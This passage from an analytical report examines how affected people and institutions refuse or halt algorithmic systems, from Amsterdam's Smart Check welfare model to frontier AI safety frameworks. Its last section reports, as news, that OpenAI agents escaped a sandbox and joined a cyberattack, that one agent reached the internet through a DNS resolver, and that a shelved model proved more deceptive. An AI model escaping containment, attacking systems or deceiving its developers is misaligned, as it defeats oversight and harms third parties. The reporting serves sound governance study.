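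Others reject Himmelreich's conclusion more directly. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common objections to democratizing AI as misconceptions, though they allow that it may have drawbacks. *Democratizing AI in public administration* (2025) calls for "maximum feasible participation" when public agencies adopt AI. The phrase comes from the American anti-poverty law of 1964, which required it of local programmes. Arnstein's complaints about sham consultation, from the same decade, suggest a weakness in this wording, because officials who dislike participation can decide that little of it is feasible.

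### Consultation and consent in Indigenous law

Governments and Indigenous peoples have argued for decades about whether a hearing is enough. Under Article 19 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult Indigenous peoples in good faith about laws and administrative measures that may affect them. They should do so through the peoples' own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent". The consent must be given without pressure, before the state acts, and by people who know the relevant facts.

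Many governments read this as a duty to consult, which means they must try to reach agreement but may go ahead without it. When the United States announced its support for the declaration in 2010, it said these provisions called for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". Canada's Supreme Court interpreted the country's constitutional duty to consult in a similar way in its 2004 *Haida Nation* judgment. It held that the duty gave Aboriginal groups no veto over the use of land while their claims to it remained unproven.

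The opposing view is that consent means little if a state can ignore a refusal. Parts of the declaration support this reading, such as Article 10, which rules out relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname had to consult the Saramaka about development on their territory and, for large projects with a major impact, also obtain their consent.

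A similar scale would help with risk scores. A county might only have to consult families about a model used to offer them support, but need their agreement to one used to send investigators. People would still dispute where a particular tool belonged on the scale. Removing a child is among the most serious things a government can do to a family. A score that slightly changes the order in which staff read reports is much less serious, but it can contribute to a removal.

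The comparison also has a limit. Indigenous peoples claim a right to govern themselves, often based on treaties and on having held their land before the state existed. Families reported to the same hotline share a problem, but they have no common government or other institution that can consent for them.

American tribes have elected councils, and they already have authority over some child welfare cases. Under the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, tribal courts generally have exclusive jurisdiction over custody proceedings for Native children who live on a reservation. If a tribal council voted on a risk model for its own agency, the decision would come from an elected body that also represents the affected community, though a parent might still disagree with it. But when a state agency wants to score tribal families, the state and the tribe each have an elected body, and the principle that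 an elected body should decide doesn't settle which one.

### How a voting rule can change the result

Whoever decides also needs a rule for counting votes. The survey from the 2022 workshops can illustrate how much the rule matters, although it asked whether predictive tools would lead to better outcomes and was not a vote on whether they should exist. Suppose that the 19 people who disagreed voted against a tool, the 5 who agreed voted for it, and the 8 who were neutral abstained.

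The table also applies each rule to the answers from before the workshop. If the study's appendix correctly reports that 19 people moved from neutral to disagreement, those answers count as 5 votes for, none against and 27 abstentions.

| Rule | Votes needed out of 32 | After the workshop | Before the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to stop | 17 against | Stops | Goes ahead |
| Two thirds to stop | 22 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
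| Majority to proceed | 17 for | Stops | Stops |
| Block by 10 percent who strongly object | 4 strongly against | Stops if at least 4 of the 19 strongly object | Goes ahead |

The same 32 people with the same opinions would stop the tool under one rule and let it go ahead under another. Under the two-thirds rule, it goes ahead with 19 opponents and 5 supporters. The last rule, which resembles a value dam, has the opposite fault: 4 people who strongly disagree could block a tool that the other 28 want. Participants could choose "strongly disagree" in the survey, but the researchers don't report how many did, so readers can't tell whether that rule would have stopped this tool.

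How the county treats neutral answers matters just as much. If it ignored them, two thirds would be 16 of the remaining 24 votes, and the 19 opponents could stop the tool. Before the workshop, only the 5 supporters would have counted, so the tool would have had the majority it needed to proceed, by 5 votes to none.

Changing who takes part can also reverse the result. If 6 more people joined and none of them opposed the tool, the 19 opponents would be exactly half of the 38 and no longer have a majority to stop it. Those 6 could be former foster children, parents whom the agency had never investigated, or agency managers whom the county had invited to give their opinions. A council should therefore settle the membership and the rule before it knows how people will vote.

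The choice of rule depends on which mistake would be worse and how much anyone knows about the tool. Before launch, when nobody has tested the tool on real families, it makes sense to require a majority to proceed, because people who are unsure haven't agreed to go ahead. If a good trial later shows that the tool prevents injuries, stopping it could harm children, so a higher threshold for stopping becomes easier to defend.

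A council could also give a panel's vote some force without handing over the decision. For example, if most of the panel opposed a tool, the council might need a two-thirds majority to go ahead and would have to publish its answer to the panel's objections. On a council of nine, the families could then stop the tool by persuading four members instead of five.

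## What happened when affected people said stop

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member panel that included benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city on work and income, but its vote was not binding. In March 2022 it told the city to abandon Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city continued, tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. The council wrote its advice before the city tested the model on recent applications, so its objections can be compared with the test results.

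### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and may pass it to investigators, who can request bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to a city official, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is based on a joint investigation of the city's welfare AI project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

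City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first check. They wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real errors. They projected that the tool would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. They also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the government, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

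The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The final version combined 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, into a risk score. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact contributes to the score.

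### The council's advice

City employees presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021 and met its members twice more. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare. In a March 2022 letter, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council called the use of an algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

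The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, adds two more reasons. The council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and it objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

If 3 percent of applicants committed fraud, the city would score 1,000 applicants to help find about 30 frauds. In the city's defense, caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud. But an accuracy test can't determine whether catching people who commit fraud justifies profiling everyone else. Unlike the council, the expert reviewers (the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte) all approved the project.

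### How a refusal became a list of changes

The city didn't ignore the advice. Its developers used it to improve the model, as this comparison shows:

| The council's objection | What the city did | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Using age and some other traits as signs of fraud is discriminatory | Removed age and other variables | The model still ranked people by personal characteristics |
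| Processing this much personal data to find few irregularities is disproportionate | Used fewer variables and took more care to show that it used data responsibly | The model still scored every application |
| The city lacks transparency and democratic control | Listed the model in a public register in 2023 | City councillors had no vote before the pilot |
| The city should end the experiment | Went on to a pilot | The experiment continued |

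A refusal that comes with reasons is easy to turn into changes to the model, because each reason identifies a problem with it, and developers can change a model even if they have no authority to end the project. Some of the changes were worth making, since the council itself had objected to the use of age, but the changes did not address its main request.

The argument about proportionality changed the most. The council had objected to profiling everyone in order to catch a few. The city responded by predicting that Smart Check would select people more accurately and so spare others needless investigations. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists proportionality as an advantage of the tool for this reason.

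Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system. If he was right, the city had little reason to consult them about variables and needed to know only whether they thought Smart Check should proceed. The council stopped engaging with the project after six months, so it never assessed the revised model. A panel could make its position harder to reinterpret by separating objections that a redesign could resolve from those that would apply to any version of the tool.

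Other organisations have responded to criticism in much the same way. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and found that many owners tried to repair a system before abandoning it. Repairs made some systems more accurate or less biased, but did not address harms that came from having the system at all.

### Bias in one direction, then the other

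In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals about 30 percent more often than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

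The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The model would therefore have replaced one unequal process with another and moved more of the burden onto migrants.

Whether a model counts as biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigation's published methodology, gives these results for the original model:

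| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. They conflict because investigators had labeled a larger share of non-Dutch applications as needing investigation. The figures imply rates of about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent for Dutch ones. The investigators' judgments may have been biased. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

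To reduce the gap, the developers reweighted the training data. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigation. This weakened the statistical link between traits common among non-Western applicants and a high risk score.

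The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the results for migrants as a whole would not ensure fairness for smaller groups, such as migrant women.

The city then ran its pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop. Councillors endorsed his decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

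### Did the pilot beat the caseworkers?

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model selected applications. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The journalists reported that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

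The published methodology mostly supports the journalists. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations generally increased while the chance of finding a problem in each one barely changed. If both are true, the number of needless investigations must have risen. Suppose caseworkers had sent 100 applications to investigators and 50 turned out to be fine. If a model sent 120 and half were again fine, 60 people would be investigated needlessly. The city's claim could still be true of the proportion of false positives, if that fell slightly, but it is unlikely to be true of their number.

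Neither side had a good comparison between the model and the old process. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to the methodology, the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot. The city's register entry may explain the difference, because it describes an employee checking applications the model had already flagged. That check can show which flags were needless, but not which applications a caseworker would have picked from the same set, so the comparison had to use results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

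The excess of investigations may have been easy to fix. More than half of the cases in the training data needed investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the cut-off for flagging someone was probably too low and that the city could have raised it.

The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. The city called its analysis of bias inconclusive, which may be reasonable for a pilot this small. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 people, drawn from equal numbers of male and female applicants. If it wrongly flagged 22 percent more women than men, that would be about 44 women and 36 men. Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. The real numbers may have been different, but a gap measured in one small pilot needn't be a lasting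 feature of the model.

One weakness of the methodology is that city officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. When the officials reran parts of their own analysis, they could not fully reproduce the earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, and its findings largely matched the city's internal reports.

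### Two readings of the failure

The council's supporters thought the pilot confirmed what its members had said. Van der Vliet told the journalists that they had not wanted it partly because it might discriminate. The city could have saved 20 months of work and spared applicants an experiment. De Zwart thought the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still pursued a fundamentally bad idea.

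The other reading is that the testing worked, because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped before the model was in routine use. De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision", since it sent the city back to caseworkers whose choices were also biased. The city has promised a report on those biases but has repeatedly postponed it.

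The council foresaw a risk of discrimination, but testing was needed to find out which groups the model would treat unfairly. Testing also gave officials figures they could act on about the caseworkers' bias, although van der Vliet said her group had always known that the existing system discriminated. The council's more distinctive contribution was to ask whether the purpose justified profiling every applicant, a question the tests were not designed to answer. Its members also wanted the city to deal with other problems, including benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and constant demands for documents.

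Groot Wassink stopped the project because officials couldn't be sure that the model did not discriminate, not because the council had told the city to stop. The city might well have adopted the model if the result had been better.

The city executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council in December 2023, after the pilot had ended, and the city council agreed in January. According to the official notice from Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, and the city would prepare a new one.

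### A coalition in St. Paul

In St. Paul, Minnesota, opponents stopped a plan before it began. The city, Ramsey County and the public schools had agreed to share data about young people. A national research organisation would have used the data to find factors that predict involvement with the juvenile justice system, so that local agencies could step in early. Critics feared that officials would racially profile children and mark them as future criminals.

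Elected bodies had already approved the agreement. The Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* reports that the school board voted for it unanimously, even though a coalition leader, Laura LaBlanc, had tried to get a delay. Officials had held a community event before the approval, but the county's public health director later said it was hard to see any relationship between what people said there and what the agreement contained.

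The opponents then formed a coalition that included more than 20 organisations and 35 other residents, according to Dignity in Schools' *Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm Celebrates Hard Won Victory*. In January 2019 the city, county and school leaders announced that they were dissolving the agreement, according to the Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019). The mayor, Melvin Carter, said, "We are here to say that we have listened."

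The coalition put pressure on officials but had no legal power to block the algorithm, and the officials who had made the agreement also ended it. Stapleton and colleagues' description of the algorithm as blocked by parents and teachers is therefore fair only as an account of the pressure. Unlike Amsterdam's council, the coalition was independent of the government and could campaign in public. It also rejected the whole agreement and asked the agencies to start again with the community as a formal partner, so officials had fewer demands they could meet with adjustments.

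Nobody tested a model in St. Paul, so the case can't show whether the opponents were right about its accuracy or bias. It also can't show whether some young people missed help they would have wanted. The leaders kept the aim of coordinating services and promised more public meetings, but some parents doubted that officials would listen to them.

### Oregon and New Zealand

In 2022, Oregon's child welfare agency dropped a tool, modelled on Allegheny County's, for screening hotline calls. Johnson and colleagues report that the decision came four years into the pilot and two weeks after an AP story about such tools. Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the agency right after the story to ask about racial bias.

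The timing suggests that publicity mattered, but it doesn't prove that the story caused the decision. This account doesn't show the families the agency had scored making that decision. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, the agency also did not reopen closed investigations, so the withdrawal protected future families but did not lead to a review of what had happened to earlier ones.

In New Zealand, a minister stopped a study that would have tested a model for predicting which children would suffer maltreatment. University of Auckland researchers had built the model and described its accuracy as "fair, approaching good". In November 2014 officials proposed to score every child born in 2015, wait two years and see whether the high-scoring children came to harm. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, child protection staff and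 police would have continued to act on reports as usual.

Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development, wrote on the briefing papers, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*. She told the NZ Herald that the government would not stand back and watch children suffer abuse just to complete a study. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), in *Governing by the Algorithm*, note that the ministry had not intended this.

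Both sides had a point, and a test of accuracy can't resolve their conflict because the test creates it. Officials had to avoid acting on the scores, or they could no longer tell whether the predictions would have come true. But by doing nothing, they might hold a warning about a child who was later hurt.

Tolley objected to the experiment but allowed work on the model to continue, with social workers assessing 20 historical cases, some with the model and some without it. The ministry had consulted experts and a Māori reference group about predictive modelling, but it wanted the ethics committee to consider the experiment in secret. The public learned of the proposal only after Tolley had stopped it, so families of newborns had no chance to object to it or support it.

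### Why agencies abandon systems

The largest collection of such cases comes from Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*. These researchers at the Data Justice Lab found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision:

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
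|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Counting the less common factors, the table lists an average of more than two per system, so it can't show which factor was decisive. An official might cite poor performance after months of protest, or protesters might draw attention to a failure that staff had already noticed. Civil society includes lawyers, researchers and campaigners as well as affected people, so the 26 cases can't all be counted as refusals by the people a system scored.

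Of the 61 cases, 31 were systems that ended only after they had gone into use, 9 were systems that ended after a pilot, and 18 were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Only 5 cases concerned child protection, so the totals are a weak guide to what happens to family risk scores.

Johnson and colleagues looked more closely at how campaigns unfold. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems in the study in at least one place, mostly by choice, and few gave public reasons. Courts and regulators could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this usually took years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut disabled people's care budgets, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

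Companies withdrew consumer products faster than governments stopped using systems on people who might not know about them. Chatbot users can see what the product does and post the results online, but a parent who never sees a risk score has nothing to post. Early notice helped in Missouri, where the state published a plan to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate its effects on 1,200 patients and found that many people would lose care. These allies of the affected people could do the technical testing themselves because the state had disclosed the method before using it.

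### The cases that are missing

Johnson and colleagues' figures don't mean that campaigns succeed 60 percent of the time. The researchers looked for systems that owners had abandoned or that critics wanted them to abandon, then chose cases with enough public documents to study. Redden and colleagues included only systems that someone had stopped. A campaign that failed without press coverage would probably appear in neither collection.

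These collections also leave out tools that drew no objection, so they can't show whether objections are a good warning of failure. Researchers would need to compare how often tools fail with and without objections. Suppose 15 of 20 tools that people objected to failed. If 75 of every 100 unopposed tools failed as well, the failure rate would be the same for both groups, and objections would not help predict which tools fail.

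A count of cancelled systems doesn't distinguish mistaken objections from sound ones. Boston school officials used an algorithm to plan bus routes that would make pick-up times fairer across the city. They hadn't consulted parents, who protested about the disruption until officials stopped the plan. Redden and colleagues reasonably use the case to argue for earlier engagement. But families who stood to gain from fairer times may have had less reason to protest.

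Agencies could produce better evidence by recording affected people's objections before testing a tool and publishing the results whether or not they keep it. Amsterdam came close to doing this, so its failure is more informative than most.

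## How AI safety evaluations now lead to a decision to stop

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after testing it on real applicants. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also test them. In 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused training or held back a model several times.

Some critics think safety evaluations can only improve systems that someone has already decided to build. Abramovich and Ma (2024), in *Evaluating Refusal*, argue that evaluations of generative AI "presuppose the continued development of generative systems". An evaluator looks for faults and the developer corrects them, so testing can make a system more acceptable without anyone asking whether people want it. Abramovich and Ma add that evaluations focused on harm may placate people who would otherwise organise against a system. They also object that evaluations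 give technical experts more authority, because a criticism may not count until a test has confirmed it.

Amsterdam's experience supports this last point, because the city stopped only after its own pilot, not when the Participation Council told it to. But Abramovich and Ma's argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge examining no particular evaluations. They also accept that refusal can block valuable uses of a technology, so they ask evaluators to consider refusal without ranking it above everything else.

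One reply is that many developers have already announced which test results should make them stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. The strength of this reply depends on what those conditions are and who applies them.

### From a test result to a decision

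In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Developers' published policies of this kind are called frontier safety frameworks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the process works in detail, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. It covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research itself. A model goes through four steps:

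1. Staff measure what it can do. They use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get around its refusals. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to release.
2. They compare the results with levels that OpenAI chose beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as tests by outside experts.
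3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, match each one with safeguards and report how well those safeguards work.
4. The group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of use. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

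The last step partly supports Abramovich and Ma. The listed options don't include advising OpenAI never to release the model, and the group promises to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Yet OpenAI also commits to withholding a model above the High threshold until the safeguards are good enough. For a model above the Critical threshold, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a stricter standard. It must then apply such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

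In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI does have an option to stop, but can use it only for a narrow set of reasons. It defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. Biased screening of families would fail both tests, because it harms people one household at a time and agencies were doing it long before 2021. Even a parent's well-founded objection to a risk score therefore couldn't trigger a halt under these rules.

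### Promises that depend on competitors

Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

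Anthropic argues that one developer's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic has therefore made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy but had let people think it had bound itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first.

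Anthropic's argument, like a county's argument about the baseline, compares a refusal with what would happen otherwise. But while a county that rejects a risk score does not make its neighbours more likely to adopt one, an AI developer that pauses may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't. That possibility makes Anthropic's worry reasonable, but it also means several developers could all continue even if each is willing to stop, because none will go first.

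OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and conclude that it was not meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment to halt. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company set "critical capability levels" and planned to test models often enough to notice when they were approaching those levels. If the available safeguards might be insufficient, its response *may* include pausing deployment or further development. The company also promised not to make a model generally available until an internal governance body had accepted the case that it was safe.

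Crossing a threshold doesn't always require a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the usual rate, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one. If computing power and efficiency together used to give a ninefold gain each year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain each year.

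On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and it did not think that model had met the threshold. Its planned responses to crossing the threshold include ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and a published risk report that an outside expert reviews. None of these measures is itself a halt to development, though they could make it safer and a bad report could lead to a halt.

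### Acceptance in Europe and a go or no-go decision in America

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the EU's AI Act now requires something similar. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks, such as those to public safety. They can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

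Under the code, a developer must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk it will accept, justify that choice and leave a margin for error. After testing a model and taking its safeguards into account, the developer determines whether the risks are acceptable, and may go ahead with development, release or use only if they are. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, and reassess the risks before continuing.

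The developer writes the standard and also judges whether its model meets it, much as OpenAI does under its own framework. The law adds an outside authority, the European Commission. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, even if the company wants to keep selling it, and can fine a company that disobeys.

It may be harder to use this power while a model is still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with EU and Californian rules, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use in only some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Several of OpenAI's most serious incidents in 2026 involved models it had not released.

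NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework addresses the broader question of whether to design, develop or deploy an AI system at all. An organisation first works out the system's purpose and setting, its likely costs and benefits, and whom it may affect. It should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision". After measuring the risks, it decides again whether to proceed, and it should also consider alternatives that don't use AI. If the risks are unacceptable, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them.

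The EU code would not apply to a hotline score, because a regression model that ranks families is not a general-purpose AI model. A county could use NIST's framework and decide at the start that a checklist or more screeners would serve its purpose better, which is close to what Baumer and Silberman wanted designers to consider. But NIST sets no level of risk at which a county must say no, and nobody enforces the decision. A county that had already signed a contract with a modeller could work through every step and still decide to go ahead.

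### Five stops in 2026

The developers themselves decided on all five of these stops:

| What stopped | Evidence | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July: staff access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use | New tests and work on the model's behaviour |
| OpenAI, late July: two weeks of training on models it intended to release | A cyberattack by its own agents and early signs of a Critical capability | Training resumed with tighter security, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
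| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet during a test | Work resumed after OpenAI changed its security controls |
| OpenAI, September: planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic, November: release of its latest model | Safety measures not keeping up with development | A six-week delay, which Anthropic may extend in January |

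Not all of these decisions came from planned tests. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed the failures that led it to suspend access to a model. It found them by letting a limited number of staff use the model, and then turned them into new evaluations. This is the kind of improvement Abramovich and Ma describe, but OpenAI stopped using the model first.

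The late July pause followed a more serious failure, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of a sandbox, the closed computer environment where the company tested them. Hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts think the models might already have passed the point at which OpenAI's framework required a halt.

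On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then continued some training and testing of Astra under the strictest security rules and kept a significant number of other tasks on hold. It also extended its automatic monitoring. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A few people on duty can therefore start a stop without a meeting of executives.

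By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats this as a reason for stronger safeguards before release. That may be consistent with its framework, since the promised halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and it seeks outside tests of them only when it thinks a deployment warrants them. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the company followed its own rule or interpreted it generously.

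The September pause began after another escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, explains that OpenAI was testing an agent without internet access on a search task. The agent found it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI promised not to resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tried to break the system again.

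Work restarted 11 days later. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop was temporary and concerned where and how to train a model. The agent's escape was evidence about its behaviour and the security of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not treat it as a reason to ask whether the model should exist.

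The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a refusal. OpenAI shelved a nearly finished model that it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

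The answer may turn out to be "never" for that version, but it was "not yet" for a model of that kind, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Amsterdam went further by ending the Smart Check project when its developers wanted about another year to improve it.

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic wanted six weeks to develop new protections and would wait longer if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was not satisfied in January. OpenAI's September pause had a condition for ending instead of a date. A condition is usually stricter, because the work stays on hold until somebody shows that the problem is solved, whereas with a date, release is the default unless somebody decides against it.

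OpenAI has since moved towards making a stop the default. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. A developer with poor evidence would then have to wait, whereas a threshold rule lets it continue until a test detects a danger.

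These cases show that the reply to Abramovich and Ma is partly right. Developers have accepted delays, and OpenAI has withheld a model because of how it behaved in tests. A conditional halt could also last forever, since OpenAI's policy would keep development halted if the company never found adequate safeguards for some Critical capability. Neither of its training pauses tested this, because each ended within about two weeks.

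But the developers stopped in order to continue more safely. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work, that neither was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the word "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that he came to see the question as "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices that developers and societies make, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed chance of disaster. That is a good reason to evaluate a model carefully, but it doesn't help someone who objects to the model's purpose, which better safeguards would leave unchanged.

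### An outside review without the power to halt

So far, developers have judged their own models. Anthropic also lets outsiders examine some of its reasoning. It publishes reports on its models' risks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

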